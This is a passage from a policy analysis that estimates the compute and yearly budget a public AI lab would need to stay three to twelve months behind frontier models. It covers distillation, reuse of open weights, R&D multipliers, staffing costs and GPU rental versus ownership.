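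The gap also describes total spending on compute, while the formula uses the compute of final training runs. On Denain and Wu's figures, OpenAI spent about $480 million on final runs in 2024, which is 15 to 18 times as much as MiniMax (about $32 million) and Z.ai (about $27 million) spent in twelve-month periods ending in 2025. The gap between individual models can be larger. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, released in September 2025, used 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP. GPT-5, released a month earlier, probably used about 10^26, or 26 times as much. The table shows the c that each combination of gap and lag implies, again with g = 5.

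| Leader's compute ÷ follower's | 4 months behind | 6 months behind | 8 months behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 25 | 5 | 2.2 |
| 10 | 200 | 20 | 6 |
| 30 | 5,400 | 180 | 33 |

A c of 5,400 is not believable, so something other than steady progress must explain the shortest lags. The choice of tests is part of the explanation. *How far behind are open models?* finds lags of 8 to 10 months on private benchmarks, and lags that long don't require an extraordinary value of c.

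Some savings may also come all at once instead of building up over the year. Suppose c is only 3, but a follower can immediately cut its compute fourfold by training on the leader's outputs. With a tenfold gap it would be four months behind, the same lag as with a c of 200 and no immediate saving. The two explanations imply very different compute requirements at longer lags. If the frontier run takes 10^27 FLOP, a lab twelve months behind would need 1.7 × 10^25 FLOP with a c of 3 and the immediate saving, but only 10^24 with a c of 200.

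The formula also implies that a lab with a constant compute share has a constant lag, and here the evidence is more encouraging. In *Open models in perpetual catch-up*, Lambert (2026) puts the lag at about six months and steady. Lambert, who works on the open Olmo models at the research institute Ai2, finds this surprising given how much more the leading American labs have to spend. Epoch AI weakly guesses that the compute gap hasn't changed much either, which would explain the steady lag. But a change in the compute gap would be hard to detect from the lag. If the compute gap doubled from 10 to 20, the lag would grow by only about two months at a c of 8, which is less than the disagreement between different tests. Tang Jie, the head of Zhipu AI, has said that the distance between American and Chinese AI may be widening.

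### DeepSeek-R1 and o1

The best-known case of a small lab matching a large one is DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight reasoning model released in January 2025, which performed about as well as OpenAI's o1. DeepSeek published enough for outsiders to work out R1's training compute. Epoch AI's *What went into training DeepSeek R1* starts from its base model, DeepSeek-V3, which has 37 billion active parameters and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens:

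6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion = 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

In the reinforcement learning that followed, the model generated about 2 trillion tokens of attempted answers. At about 8 operations per active parameter per token, this added 6 × 10^23 FLOP. DeepSeek didn't disclose how many answers the model generated at each step, so this figure could be too high by a factor of two. The whole run took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP.

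For o1, Epoch AI has only a speculative figure of 4 × 10^25 FLOP. It assumes that OpenAI built o1 on GPT-4o and that post-training added little. If that is right, R1 needed a tenth of the compute of the model it matched. The comparison is with o1 itself and not with the frontier on the day R1 came out, so g drops out of the formula and c = 10^(1/L). The result depends heavily on how one counts the lag:

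| Lag | Months | Implied c |
|---|---|---|
| From o1's first public version to R1 | 4 | 1,000 |
| Epoch AI's estimate of how far behind DeepSeek was | 6 | 100 |
| Cloutier and colleagues' estimate for open models catching up with o1 | 8.5 | 26 |
| From when OpenAI first had o1 privately | 14 | 7 |

The last row uses Buck's remark that OpenAI kept o1 to itself for about ten months. The row above assumes the open model that caught up used about as much compute as R1.

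The estimate for o1 is an even bigger problem because it is speculative and could be off by a factor of about 30. R1 may have used more compute than o1, so we can't determine c from this pair. The comparison does show that 4 × 10^24 FLOP was enough to reach o1's level on published benchmarks by January 2025, and a public lab could have planned around that without knowing anything about OpenAI's run.

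The two base models make a slightly better pair because the lag between them is less ambiguous. On Cloutier and colleagues' composite score, GPT-4o from May 2024 gets 95.5 and DeepSeek-V3 from December 2024 gets 94.1. If nearly all of the 4 × 10^25 FLOP went into GPT-4o, V3 came close to its score seven and a half months later with a twelfth of the compute, and c was about 55. If GPT-4o took a third of that compute, c was about 9.

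R1 also came out at an unusually good time for followers. *How far behind are open models?* finds that the gap was smallest around then. *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, from the American technology policy organisation SCSP, puts the gap between the best American and Chinese models at about 3 ECI points in January 2025 and 9 that November, based on Epoch AI's chart. Reasoning training was new, and even the leaders had not yet put much compute into it. A lab that planned to repeat R1's success every year would be relying on a similar breakthrough each time.

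### Inventing better methods

Epoch AI describes three ways a lab with little compute can reduce how much it needs: inventing better methods, copying the leaders' methods, and training on the outputs of the leaders' models. Epoch asks whether such a lab can catch up completely, so it counts only savings that help followers more than leaders. A lab that accepts a fixed lag can also count methods that everyone adopts, because it only has to match an old model, and those methods reduce the compute needed to do so.

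A shortage of compute does seem to encourage invention. DeepSeek developed multi-head latent attention, which reduces the memory a model needs while it generates text, and a less compute-intensive form of reinforcement learning that scores each answer against other answers to the same question. DeepSeek-V3 clearly outperforms Meta's Llama 3 70B, which took about twice as much compute, and Epoch AI attributes this to better methods. A small lab can also take a chance on an untested idea, because it loses less if the run fails.

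The leaders have more of almost everything else that research needs. They can test whether an idea still works at large scale and hire people away from their rivals. Junior research scientists earn around $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. The modern Transformer-based language model, scaling laws and reasoning models all came from OpenAI or Google. Epoch AI concludes that invention doesn't favour labs with little compute and may well favour the leaders. A public lab should hire people who could make such discoveries, but it has no reason to assume in its budget that they will.

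### Copying the leaders' methods

Copying is more dependable, though the copies are often imperfect. The academic team that nearly reproduced AlphaFold 2 within seven months used roughly half as much compute, and its model scored 80.3% on a measure of accuracy, compared with 90.2% for AlphaFold 2. A lab that is already close to the frontier can also copy very quickly. Epoch AI has heard by word of mouth that Anthropic reproduced OpenAI's reasoning method within about two weeks of the announcement of o1.

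But knowledge flows in both directions. The leaders read the papers of open-model developers, and researchers move both to and from the richer labs. Economists who study innovation seem to think that firms benefit a great deal from each other's research. In one estimate, a company's market value rises by 2% to 3% when other firms with similar technology raise their research spending by 10%. Epoch AI still doubts that copying comes close to making up for a tenfold gap in compute.

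Followers can also buy the same kinds of training tasks the leaders use. Much of current post-training uses reinforcement learning environments, which are simulated workplaces or software systems where a program can check whether the model has completed a task. According to Lambert's *Reading today's open-closed performance gap* (2026), the leading American labs pay huge sums for new environments, and the labs close behind them buy similar ones later at a steep discount. Lambert thinks people who attribute Chinese progress mainly to distillation overlook this. It is one of the more useful findings for a public lab, which can buy training tasks without access to anyone's model. Buying later saves money, but the lab still needs the compute to run the training.

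### Distillation

Distillation originally meant training a small model on the probabilities that a larger teacher model assigns to every possible next word, not just on the text the teacher writes. Of the three approaches, Epoch AI considers distillation the most plausible explanation of how labs with little compute keep up.

DeepSeek's own experiment gives an idea of how much a small model can learn this way. The company trained several of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models on about 800,000 examples, mostly written by R1. The table shows their scores on AIME (competition mathematics for school students), MATH (a broader set of mathematics problems) and GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science). The compute column assumes that all the Qwen2.5 models trained on 18 trillion tokens, as the largest one did.

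| Model | Active parameters | Training compute | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 37 billion | 4 × 10^24 FLOP | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Distilled Qwen | 32 billion | 3.5 × 10^24 | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Distilled Qwen | 14 billion | 1.5 × 10^24 | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Distilled Qwen | 7 billion | 7.6 × 10^23 | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Distilled Qwen | 1.5 billion | 1.6 × 10^23 | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

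The distilled model with 7 billion parameters used about a fifth of R1's compute and reached 95% of R1's score on MATH, but only about 70% of its scores on the two harder tests. The largest distilled model used nearly as much compute as R1 and still did worse. Distillation looks much better when distilled models are compared with models that had no teacher. By Epoch AI's reading, it reduces the pre-training compute needed for a given score several-fold on GPQA and by several orders of magnitude on MATH. The large difference between the two tests suggests that the MATH result is weak evidence of general ability.

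Broader comparisons suggest that distillation saves less compute. Ai2's Olmo 3 beat the best open models of its size on several benchmarks after training on a sixth as many tokens. Distillation was only one part of its training method, so Epoch AI treats the factor of 6 as an upper limit on distillation's savings. OpenAI's "mini" models, which it distils from its larger ones, probably have several times fewer parameters, and in direct comparisons people preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini only 56% of the time. Epoch AI guesses overall that distillation shrinks a tenfold gap in compute severalfold but doesn't close it.

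*Apertus LLM Family Expansion via Distillation and Quantization (2026)* describes how a publicly funded Swiss project used its 8-billion-parameter model to teach three smaller ones. The smaller models trained on 1.7 trillion tokens, compared with 15 trillion for the teacher, and producing all three took less than 12% of the teacher's pre-training compute. Distillation let the project offer more sizes with little extra compute, but the project had to train the teacher first, and none of the smaller models is closer to the frontier than the teacher was.

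### Extraction from Claude

The companies that follow the frontier most closely have distilled other companies' models. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of collecting over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, and attributes 13 million of those exchanges to MiniMax. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to the new model within 24 hours. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published seven months later, attributes over 151 million exchanges to Alibaba between May and July, and 23 million to Moonshot.

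If an exchange contains about 10,000 tokens, as Lambert has suggested, MiniMax may have collected over 100 billion tokens and Alibaba about 1.5 trillion. Distilling R1 into the Qwen models took only about 4 billion. Either lab's total is large enough to improve a model's post-training substantially.

They don't show how much compute the labs saved. Anthropic competes with these companies and supports restrictions on selling them chips, so it has an interest in a high estimate. NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) goes further, describing distillation as the core of the Chinese labs' development. The agencies call DeepSeek's quoted training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out the cost of distilled data. But their list of models that DeepSeek used for R1 and V3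 includes GPT-5, which came out seven months after R1, so part of the list can only apply to later versions. Stanford CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report* quotes DeepSeek as saying that V3's base model was trained only on ordinary web pages and e-books, without synthetic data. That statement doesn't cover post-training, where distillation is most useful. SCSP acknowledges that benchmark scores can't separate a lab's own progress from what it gained through distillation.

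The agencies report that Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5, which came out in June 2026. Government institutes were already testing Kimi K3 in July. If the agencies are right, a follower can use a frontier model's outputs within weeks, long before it understands how the leader built the model. This kind of immediate saving could explain a four-month lag.

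### What distillation can't supply

A distilled model may do well on the tasks its teacher demonstrated and poorly on others. OpenAI's mini models are often weaker on questions that require a lot of factual knowledge. Very small models also have limited capacity, and Epoch AI would be surprised if one a hundred times smaller than its teacher kept the same broad range of abilities.

Learning from reasoning text takes more compute per example, because each example is 5 to 20 times as long as an ordinary answer. *Scale or Reason? (2025)* compares two ways of spending the same compute: training a model on a teacher's reasoning, or training a larger model on ordinary instructions and answers. The larger model was usually as good or better. Training on reasoning became competitive only at 7 billion parameters and above, mainly on open-ended tasks. A public lab's main model would be far larger than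 that, but the result is still a reason to weigh the method's accuracy against the compute it uses.

Distillation may also matter less as reinforcement learning takes up more of the training. Training on a teacher's outputs can give a model a good start, but the model must then learn from its own attempts, so a follower would still need its own environments and the compute to use them. Lambert expects distillation to become less relevant for this reason.

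### Savings that c already includes

The estimates of c between 10 and 16 come from models whose developers were inventing, copying and, in many cases, distilling, so the estimates already include the savings from all three.

Suppose a lab wants to be six months behind and uses g = 4 and c = 8. It needs 18% of the frontier's compute, or 1.8 × 10^26 FLOP when the frontier run takes 10^27. If it then divides that figure by 3 because it plans to distil, it will buy only enough compute for a run of 5.9 × 10^25 FLOP and end up almost ten months behind.

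A public lab may have to adjust the measured c downward instead. It can't open thousands of accounts under false names, and the leaders' terms may forbid it to train a competing model on their outputs. If the companies behind the measured c got part of their savings that way, the lab's own c will be lower. The lab could still learn from open-weight models where their licences allow it, and some of those models were themselves trained on outputs extracted from the leaders. The risk of a lower c is another reason to prepare for a c of 3.

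### Starting from published weights

A follower can also skip pre-training by downloading the best open-weight model and using its own compute for post-training, to add languages, specialist skills or better reasoning. It then starts as far behind the frontier as the open model, whose developer has already supplied the compute for pre-training.

The saving can be large. DeepSeek-V3's pre-training took about $5.3 million in compute at rental prices. According to heise online's *Deepseek-R1*, the reasoning training that turned it into R1 cost $294,000 on 512 H800 chips, or about 6% as much. Epoch AI had estimated $1 million before DeepSeek published the figure. At these ratios, a lab that started from a model pre-trained with 10^26 FLOP would need 6 × 10^24 to 2 × 10^25 FLOP of its own. It would probably need more today, because reinforcement learning has grown since R1, and neither figure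 includes experiments.

The lab also has to add its own working time to the lag. If the open model was four months behind the frontier when it came out, and adapting it takes three months, the adapted model will be seven months behind on release unless the adaptation makes it more capable in general. On CAISI's tests, one of the best open models was eight months behind, so a model adapted from it would be eleven months behind.

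Ukraine has chosen this route and is fine-tuning Google's open-weight Gemma into a national language model. Oleksandr Bornyakov, the acting minister of digital transformation, explains in the foreword to the Tony Blair Institute's *Open Source* (2026) that the country is doing this because "sovereignty means owning the adaptation layer". Gemma models are much smaller than the leading open-weight models, so Ukraine's will probably be further behind the frontier than the usual four to eight months. That may not matter much for a government assistant that works in Ukrainian. India, the United Arab Emirates and Sweden have also built national models on existing open ones.

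The institute thinks most governments should do the same, because a national model built from scratch would cost billions and fall behind the frontier within months. A lab that aims for a fixed lag already expects to be months behind, so the objection about falling behind applies only if its funding stops after one model. The cost objection is much stronger, because a country that mainly wants a useful model in its own language will find it hard to justify paying for pre-training while good open weights are available.

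This route is weak because it depends on a few companies that can stop publishing their models. A lab can keep using weights it has already downloaded, but they fall further behind the frontier over time. If the last good open model was four months behind and nobody released another, a lab that relied on it would be sixteen months behind a year later. Meta argued for open models in 2024, then moved towards keeping its next generation closed, and then reportedly planned to offer open versions "eventually". Alibaba keeps its best models closed. Baidu, by contrast, opened a model after R1 that it had been expected to keep closed.

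The institute adds that a country using open weights still depends on foreign chips and cloud services, and can become tied to the suppliers whose hardware runs a particular model best. The country also can't inspect or change pre-training choices, such as which texts the developer left out. If a lab is meant as insurance against losing access to frontier models, open weights only partly protect it, because some open models depend on access to those same frontier models. Such a lab needs people who can carry out large-scale pre-training, even if it doesn't do so every year.

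### If the leaders close up

The leading labs are already trying to make imitation harder. Anthropic shows customers summaries of its models' reasoning instead of the full text, and has tightened identity checks. The US agencies recommend that companies subtly alter the answers they give to suspected distillers, which would make the collected data less useful. Companies can also withhold a model. Anthropic has seen no attempts to distil Mythos 5 or Mythos Preview, which are not available to the general public.

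Partial restrictions may not achieve much. *The Distillation Game (2026)* trained a small Llama model on the outputs of commercial frontier models. The small model solved 3% of a set of school mathematics problems when trained only on questions and answers, and 52% to 55% when the training data included the frontier models' reasoning. Training on summaries of the reasoning helped less than training on the full text, but still noticeably. On harder problems, including the reasoning added only 1 to 5 percentage points. So far, restrictions have also hindered labs that obey them more than labs that don't. The volume of extraction that Anthropic reported was far greater in September than in February, although better detection may account for some of the increase.

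In the formula, secrecy about methods increases d and less access to outputs lowers c, but neither changes the frontier growth rate, g. The table applies this to a lab six months behind, with g = 4 and a frontier run of 10^27 FLOP.

| Situation | c | Knowledge delay | Follower's run | Compared with full access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full access to methods and outputs | 8 | None | 1.8 × 10^26 FLOP | 1 |
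| Less access to outputs | 3 | None | 2.9 × 10^26 | 1.6 times |
| Methods arrive late | 8 | 3 months | 3.0 × 10^26 | 1.7 times |
| Both | 3 | 3 months | 3.8 × 10^26 | 2.1 times |
| Methods arrive too late to help | Any | 6 months | 5.0 × 10^26 | 2.8 times |

In the last row, the lab has to match the old frontier model using the methods that produced it, and its only advantage from waiting is that frontier runs have doubled in size over the six months. Even complete secrecy raises the requirement less than threefold. The increase is much larger for a lab that is further behind, because it relies more on better methods. A lab twelve months behind would need 3.1 × 10^25 FLOP with full access and 2.5 × 10^26, eight times as much, if no new methods reached it during the year.

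If the lab can't buy more compute, it falls further behind. A lab that planned to be six months behind but had only enough compute for a run of 1.8 × 10^26 FLOP would be almost ten months behind, assuming a c of 3 and a three-month delay.

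## From a training run to a lab's yearly budget

Cloud companies rent out AI chips by the hour, so anyone who knows how many chip-hours a training run takes can put a price on it. Denain and Wu use the standard equation:

cost = FLOP ÷ (peak speed × utilisation × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

Nvidia's H100 has a peak speed of 9.89 × 10^14 operations a second when it calculates with 16-bit numbers. At 35% utilisation it performs about 1.25 × 10^18 operations an hour, so a run of 10^27 FLOP takes about 800 million chip-hours. At $2 an hour, the usual rental price of an H100 until recently, the run costs $1.6 billion.

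DeepSeek-V3 provides a check on the equation. Its pre-training took 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, which the equation converts into 2.6 million chip-hours and $5.3 million, the same as DeepSeek's own figure. DeepSeek also assumed $2 per chip-hour, so the match supports the number of chip-hours but not the price.

The table applies the follower's compute share to the $1.6 billion run, with no knowledge delay.

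| Growth and efficiency rates | 12 months behind | 6 months behind | 3 months behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| g = 5, c = 3 | $0.11 billion | $0.41 billion | $0.82 billion |
| g = 5, c = 16 | $0.02 billion | $0.18 billion | $0.54 billion |
| g = 4, c = 8 (central values) | $0.05 billion | $0.28 billion | $0.67 billion |

The budgets below use the first row, because a lab that may not be able to distil should plan on a low c.

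The peak speed in the equation has to be for the same number format as the peak used to measure utilisation. Chips calculate faster with less precise numbers, and Denain and Wu use 1.513 × 10^15 operations a second for models trained with 8-bit numbers. Combining that speed with a utilisation measured against the 16-bit peak would put the cost of the frontier run at $1.05 billion, a third too low. DeepSeek trained V3 largely with 8-bit numbers, and the run reached 35% of the 16-bit peak, or 23% of the 8-bit peak. Nvidia also advertises a speed twice as high for calculations in which half the numbers are zero, but ordinary training runs can't use it.

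Utilisation is harder to predict. Denain and Wu assume 15% to 35% for pre-training on the H800, a version of the H100 with slower connections between chips. At 15%, the frontier run would cost $3.7 billion. Reinforcement learning lowers utilisation further because the model spends much of the time generating text. Denain and Wu put utilisation during reinforcement learning at 5% to 20% in one place and 1% to 10% in another. If half of the 10^27 operations were reinforcement learning at 10% utilisation, the run would cost $3.6 billion. A lab that copies the leaders' newer training methods should therefore expect to pay more per operation than DeepSeek paid for V3.

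### Experiments and unreleased models

These prices cover only the final run. The R&D multiplier, m, adds the experiments, the synthetic data and the models that never come out. A lab that budgeted $0.41 billion for a model six months behind the frontier would have nothing left for finding out how to train it. Denain and Wu's estimates for three companies give these multipliers:

| Company | Period | R&D compute spending | Share for final runs | m |
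|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% | 10.4 |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% | 8.1 |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% | 4.4 |

Z.ai and MiniMax disclosed their R&D compute spending when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange. Denain and Wu estimated the training compute of the models each company had released, shifting the dates by one quarter because a company pays for a model some months before it comes out. They converted the compute into dollars 50,000 times, each time drawing a new utilisation and price (mostly between $1.50 and $3 an hour). Within each draw, they used the same price and utilisation for every model, since these depend largely on the market. As a result, errors in them don't average out across models.

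The error bars are wide for all three companies. Training Hailuo 02, one of MiniMax's video generators, could have cost from $5 million to $51 million. Excluding the Hailuo models lowers the share for final runs to 12.2%, with a 90% range of 6.4% to 23.5%, so m is between 4 and 16. That calculation still counts the research behind Hailuo as R&D spending, so it probably overestimates m.

Z.ai's figure includes only the fees it paid to outside compute providers. Z.ai also has some hardware of its own, so its true m may be higher than 8. Epoch AI lists $183 million of R&D compute for the first half of 2025, which leaves only about $33 million for the six months before. When spending rises that fast, moving the twelve-month window by a quarter can change the ratio considerably.

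OpenAI's $5 billion comes from documents it showed investors in September 2024, before the year was over. They listed $3 billion for training and $1 billion for research, a cost spread over "multiple years". Epoch AI assumed two years, so it counted $2 billion for research. The largest final run was GPT-4.5's, whose cost Epoch AI estimated from 40,000 to 100,000 H100s running for 90 to 165 days. The estimate is $130 million with every input at its low end and $1.2 billion with every input at its high end.

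A follower should in theory need fewer experiments, because the leaders have already found out what works. MiniMax's low multiplier and its large-scale distillation of Claude fit this idea, but Z.ai's multiplier doesn't, because it is close to OpenAI's. Denain and Wu conclude that three companies are too few to settle the question.

Older evidence points to a smaller multiplier. *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) estimates that developing a model took 1.2 to 4 times the compute of its final run, based partly on GPT-3 and two open models of similar size, OPT-175B and BLOOM. OPT-175B was Meta's attempt to reproduce GPT-3, so it is closer to a follower's project than anything OpenAI did in 2024. But the range covers work on a single model, while m also includes basic research and abandoned projects, and a lab that has to produce a new model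 every year will have some of both.

An m of 8 is close to Z.ai's ratio and to MiniMax's without video, and doesn't assume that followers get their experiments cheaply. For a lab that completes one final run a year, with g = 5 and c = 3, the yearly compute budgets are:

| R&D multiplier | 12 months behind | 6 months behind | 3 months behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| m = 4 | $0.4 billion | $1.7 billion | $3.3 billion |
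| m = 8 | $0.9 billion | $3.3 billion | $6.5 billion |
| m = 12 | $1.3 billion | $5.0 billion | $9.8 billion |

With c = 16 and an m of 8, the budgets fall to $0.16 billion, $1.4 billion and $4.3 billion.

The last row of the table is there because m depends on utilisation. Denain and Wu give a typical pre-training utilisation of about 23%. If Z.ai had achieved 35% with the same total bill, its final runs would have cost a third less and its m would have been about 12. A lab that plans on 35% utilisation and an m of 8 is therefore assuming that it runs its experiments more efficiently than Z.ai did. A lab three months behind also has less time to learn from the leaders, which is another reason for it to plan on the higher m.

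The method gives sensible results for 2025. GPT-5 probably took about 10^26 FLOP. With the central values of g = 4 and c = 8, a lab six months behind it would have needed a final run costing $28 million and a compute budget of about $230 million. Z.ai spent $216 million and MiniMax $141 million. The inputs are too uncertain to expect so close a match, and neither company was necessarily six months behind, but the comparison suggests that the method's budgets are at least the right order of magnitude. The budgets in the current example are much larger because its frontier run is ten times the size of GPT-5's.

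### Staff and users

Epoch AI has also broken down what three companies spend on everything else. The Anthropic column is based on press reports of the company's projections and doesn't separate staff from other costs.

| Spending in millions of dollars | Anthropic, 2025 | MiniMax, January to September 2025 | Z.ai, January to June 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| R&D compute | 4,100 | 142 | 183 |
| Compute for serving users | 2,700 | 38 | 9 |
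| Staff | 2,900 (with other costs) | 48 | 72 |
| Other | | 86 | 48 |

MiniMax spent 34% as much on staff as on R&D compute, and Z.ai spent 39%. At Z.ai's ratio, a lab six months behind would spend about $1.3 billion on staff. Cottier and colleagues put the typical cost of an AI researcher or engineer at $330,000 a year, so this would pay for about 4,000 people. A public lab probably doesn't need that many, since a larger training run takes more chips but not many more researchers.

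A staff of 1,000 at $330,000 each would cost $0.33 billion whatever the lag. This would add almost 40% to the compute budget of a lab twelve months behind, but only 5% to that of a lab three months behind. The $330,000 includes company shares, which a public lab can't offer. It would have to pay higher salaries or accept that some of its best people will leave.

Other costs came to 26% of R&D compute spending at Z.ai and 61% at MiniMax. They probably include sales and marketing, which a public lab can mostly do without, but it would still have to pay for expert-written data and reinforcement learning environments. At Z.ai's ratio, a lab six months behind the frontier with 1,000 staff would spend about $4.5 billion a year, not counting the cost of serving users.

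The cost of serving users depends on how many there are and how much they use the model. It was equal to 5% of the cost of R&D compute at Z.ai, 27% at MiniMax and 66% at Anthropic. At these ratios, a lab six months behind would spend an extra $0.2 billion to $2.2 billion. The $2.7 billion Anthropic spent on serving users helped bring in $4.5 billion of revenue, but a free public service would have to cover the whole cost from its grant. A lab that only published its weights would leave the cost to whoever ran the model. Funders would do well to keep a separate budget for serving users, because otherwise serving a popular model would take chips away from training its successor.

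These sums are large for a public body but small compared with what the leading labs spend. Josh You's *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure from July to September 2026 at an annual rate of nearly $40 billion. The compute budget of a lab six months behind is about 8% of that, although Anthropic's figure includes serving customers. The same budget is more than a quarter of the $12.4 billion that Garicano and Saa-Requejo give for private AI investment in China in 2025. They judge that a slightly older model is "probably affordable" for a coalition of countries. That looks right for a lag of twelve months, but a lag of six months would be a serious commitment even for a coalition.

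### The price of a chip-hour

The $2 price is out of date. Renting an H100 on a one-year contract cost $1.70 an hour in October 2025 and $2.35 by March 2026, according to SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage*. In mid-October 2026, transactions averaged $2.74 an hour, while the median advertised price was $3.53, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). At $2.74, the yearly compute budgets with an m of 8 rise to $1.2 billion, $4.5 billion and $8.9 billion.

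H100 rents rose because AI agents and image and video generation increased demand faster than companies could install chips. Most people in the industry had expected rents to fall as Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips arrived, because Blackwell does the same work for less. Memory also became much more expensive, server makers raised prices by more than their costs had risen, and some cloud companies delayed new data centres as a result. SemiAnalysis helps arrange rentals and sells price data, so it has a commercial interest in this market, but the other price series also show large increases.

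Over the longer period since 2023, the performance per dollar of AI chips has grown by a factor of 1.49 a year, with a 90% range of 1.36 to 1.66, according to Epoch AI. It divides the total performance of all the AI chips sold in a quarter by the money spent on them. This growth factor is the price-performance rate, h. It is adjusted for inflation, and the unadjusted figure is 1.45. The measure weights each operation by its number of bits, so doing twice as many operations at half the precision does not count as an improvement.

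A separate study of Nvidia's data-centre chips gives nearly the same rate. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (2026) finds that their speed with 16-bit numbers has doubled every 1.43 years and their release price every 5.03 years:

2^(1/1.43) ÷ 2^(1/5.03) = 1.41

Performance per dollar rose in jumps. It grew by only 6% a year from 2023 to mid-2024, then roughly doubled in a year as buyers switched to Blackwell. A lab that bought all its chips just before such a switch would have missed most of the gain for as long as it used them.

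Some of the best-value chips in Epoch AI's data aren't available to a public lab at the prices Epoch AI uses. Google's TPU v6e gives almost six times as much performance per dollar as an H100, but only at the price Google pays its manufacturing partners. Epoch AI leaves out the margin that Google's cloud customers pay on top.

The rate also describes purchase prices, but rents can move differently. *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑* (정, 2026) quotes early September prices from the trading platform Ornn of $3.28 an hour for an H100 and $6.75 for a B200, a Blackwell chip. The B200 is about 2.3 times as fast at 16 bits, so renting it saved only about 10% per operation. Buyers gained much more from moving to Blackwell, since a GB200, another Blackwell chip, gives 1.76 times as much performance per dollar as an H100.

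Blackwell rental prices seem to have risen further since then. EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) gives $9.52 an hour for a B200 in late November. That works out to about $4.20 for an hour of H100 work, which would raise the cost of the frontier run from $1.6 billion to $3.4 billion.

A dollar spent on renting an H100 bought about 38% less computation at the October 2026 price of $2.74 than at the October 2025 price of $1.70. The two prices come from different indexes, so the exact figure is doubtful, but h was clearly below 1 for renters that year. An h of 1.5 is still reasonable for a plan that covers several years, but next year's budget should use prices that suppliers have quoted.

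### Renting and owning

Cottier and colleagues priced the same training runs at public cloud rates and at the cost of owning the hardware, which includes electricity and the value the chips lost during the run. Renting cost about twice as much on average. The comparison ends in 2023, and public rates overstate what large customers pay under private agreements.

By a rough calculation with newer prices, owning chips becomes cheaper than renting them after at least two to three years of constant use. An H100 cost about $26,000 in 2025. In Cottier and colleagues' breakdown, chips made up 44% of the cost of owning, the rest of the servers 29%, and the network between them 17%. In those proportions, all the hardware together costs about $53,000 per chip. A lab renting at $2 an hour would spend that much after three years of constant use, and a lab renting at $2.74 would spend it after about two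 years and three months. Electricity, buildings, repairs and interest would lengthen both periods, as would any time the chips stood idle.

The answer therefore depends on how long old chips remain worth using. In early 2026, SemiAnalysis found customers renewing H100 contracts at the rates they had signed two or three years earlier, some of them until 2028, although many analysts had expected the chips to lose their value quickly. An owner would have done well in those years. If supply catches up with demand, an owner bears the loss in the chips' value, while a renter can switch to cheaper chips when the contract ends.

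Owning chips also requires far more money up front than renting them. Cottier and colleagues estimate that the hardware used to train GPT-4 cost $800 million to acquire, while the training run cost $40 million in hardware depreciation and electricity. A lab six months behind with a yearly compute budget of $3.3 billion would keep about 190,000 H100s busy all year. Buying them with their servers and network would cost about $10 billion, three times the yearly rent. A lab twelve months behind would need about 49,000 chips, or $2.6 billion of hardware.

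Public labs often assume they can rent at the prices the largest companies pay. SemiAnalysis divides the rental market into three parts. Rentals of up to three months are mostly leftover capacity, contracts from three months to about three years serve smaller AI companies, and the leading labs dominate contracts of four to five years. These longest contracts typically start at 50 megawatts, or about 24,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, which do roughly the work of 60,000 H100s. Cloud companies like such contracts because they can borrow against the guaranteed income. The customer, in turn, gets a say in the design of the cluster.

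A lab six months behind would be large enough for such a contract, while one twelve months behind would fall slightly short of the usual size. Either would struggle to sign if its government approves money one year at a time. Cloud companies also now often ask for more than 20% of the price in advance. A government guarantee for the full term might help more than a larger grant for the first year. Large cloud companies already provide this kind of guarantee for some AI labs, which lets the data-centre owner borrow on better terms.

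Without a long contract, a lab has to take whatever capacity is left. In early 2026, SemiAnalysis asked providers for just 64 H100s or H200s, and half were sold out. Customers had already booked all the new capacity due before August or September. Providers rarely change their on-demand prices, but the changes are large. Nebius, a cloud company, raised its hourly rates for four types of Nvidia chip by 17% to 21% on 1 October (Scott, 2026, *Nebius (NASDAQ: NBIS) Hikes AI Compute Prices By Up To 21%*).

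Even the largest customers pay more when they need chips quickly. Makhana Mornings' *Anthropic results put compute contracts in focus* (2026) reports that Anthropic's costs in the third quarter of 2026 included $5 billion of short-term compute, which the company says was significantly more expensive than similar capacity under multi-year contracts. Forlini's *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (2026), citing the company's stock market filing, reports that Anthropic now plans to set up its own data centres. A public lab that needs extra chips for a final run at short notice should budget for the advertised $3.53 an hour, which raises the cost of a run six months behind the frontier from $0.41 billion to $0.73 billion.

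## Whether a constant lag needs a shrinking or a growing budget

A lab that stays a fixed number of months behind needs a growing budget whenever frontier training compute grows faster than computation gets cheaper. Since 2020, frontier compute has grown much faster. Lab B, which stays one year behind the frontier, needed a run of 2 × 10^25 FLOP in year 0 and 2.5 × 10^27 in year 3, 125 times as much. If a dollar buys 1.49 times as much computation each year, it buys 3.3 times as much after three years, so the cost of Lab B's run rises about 38-fold.

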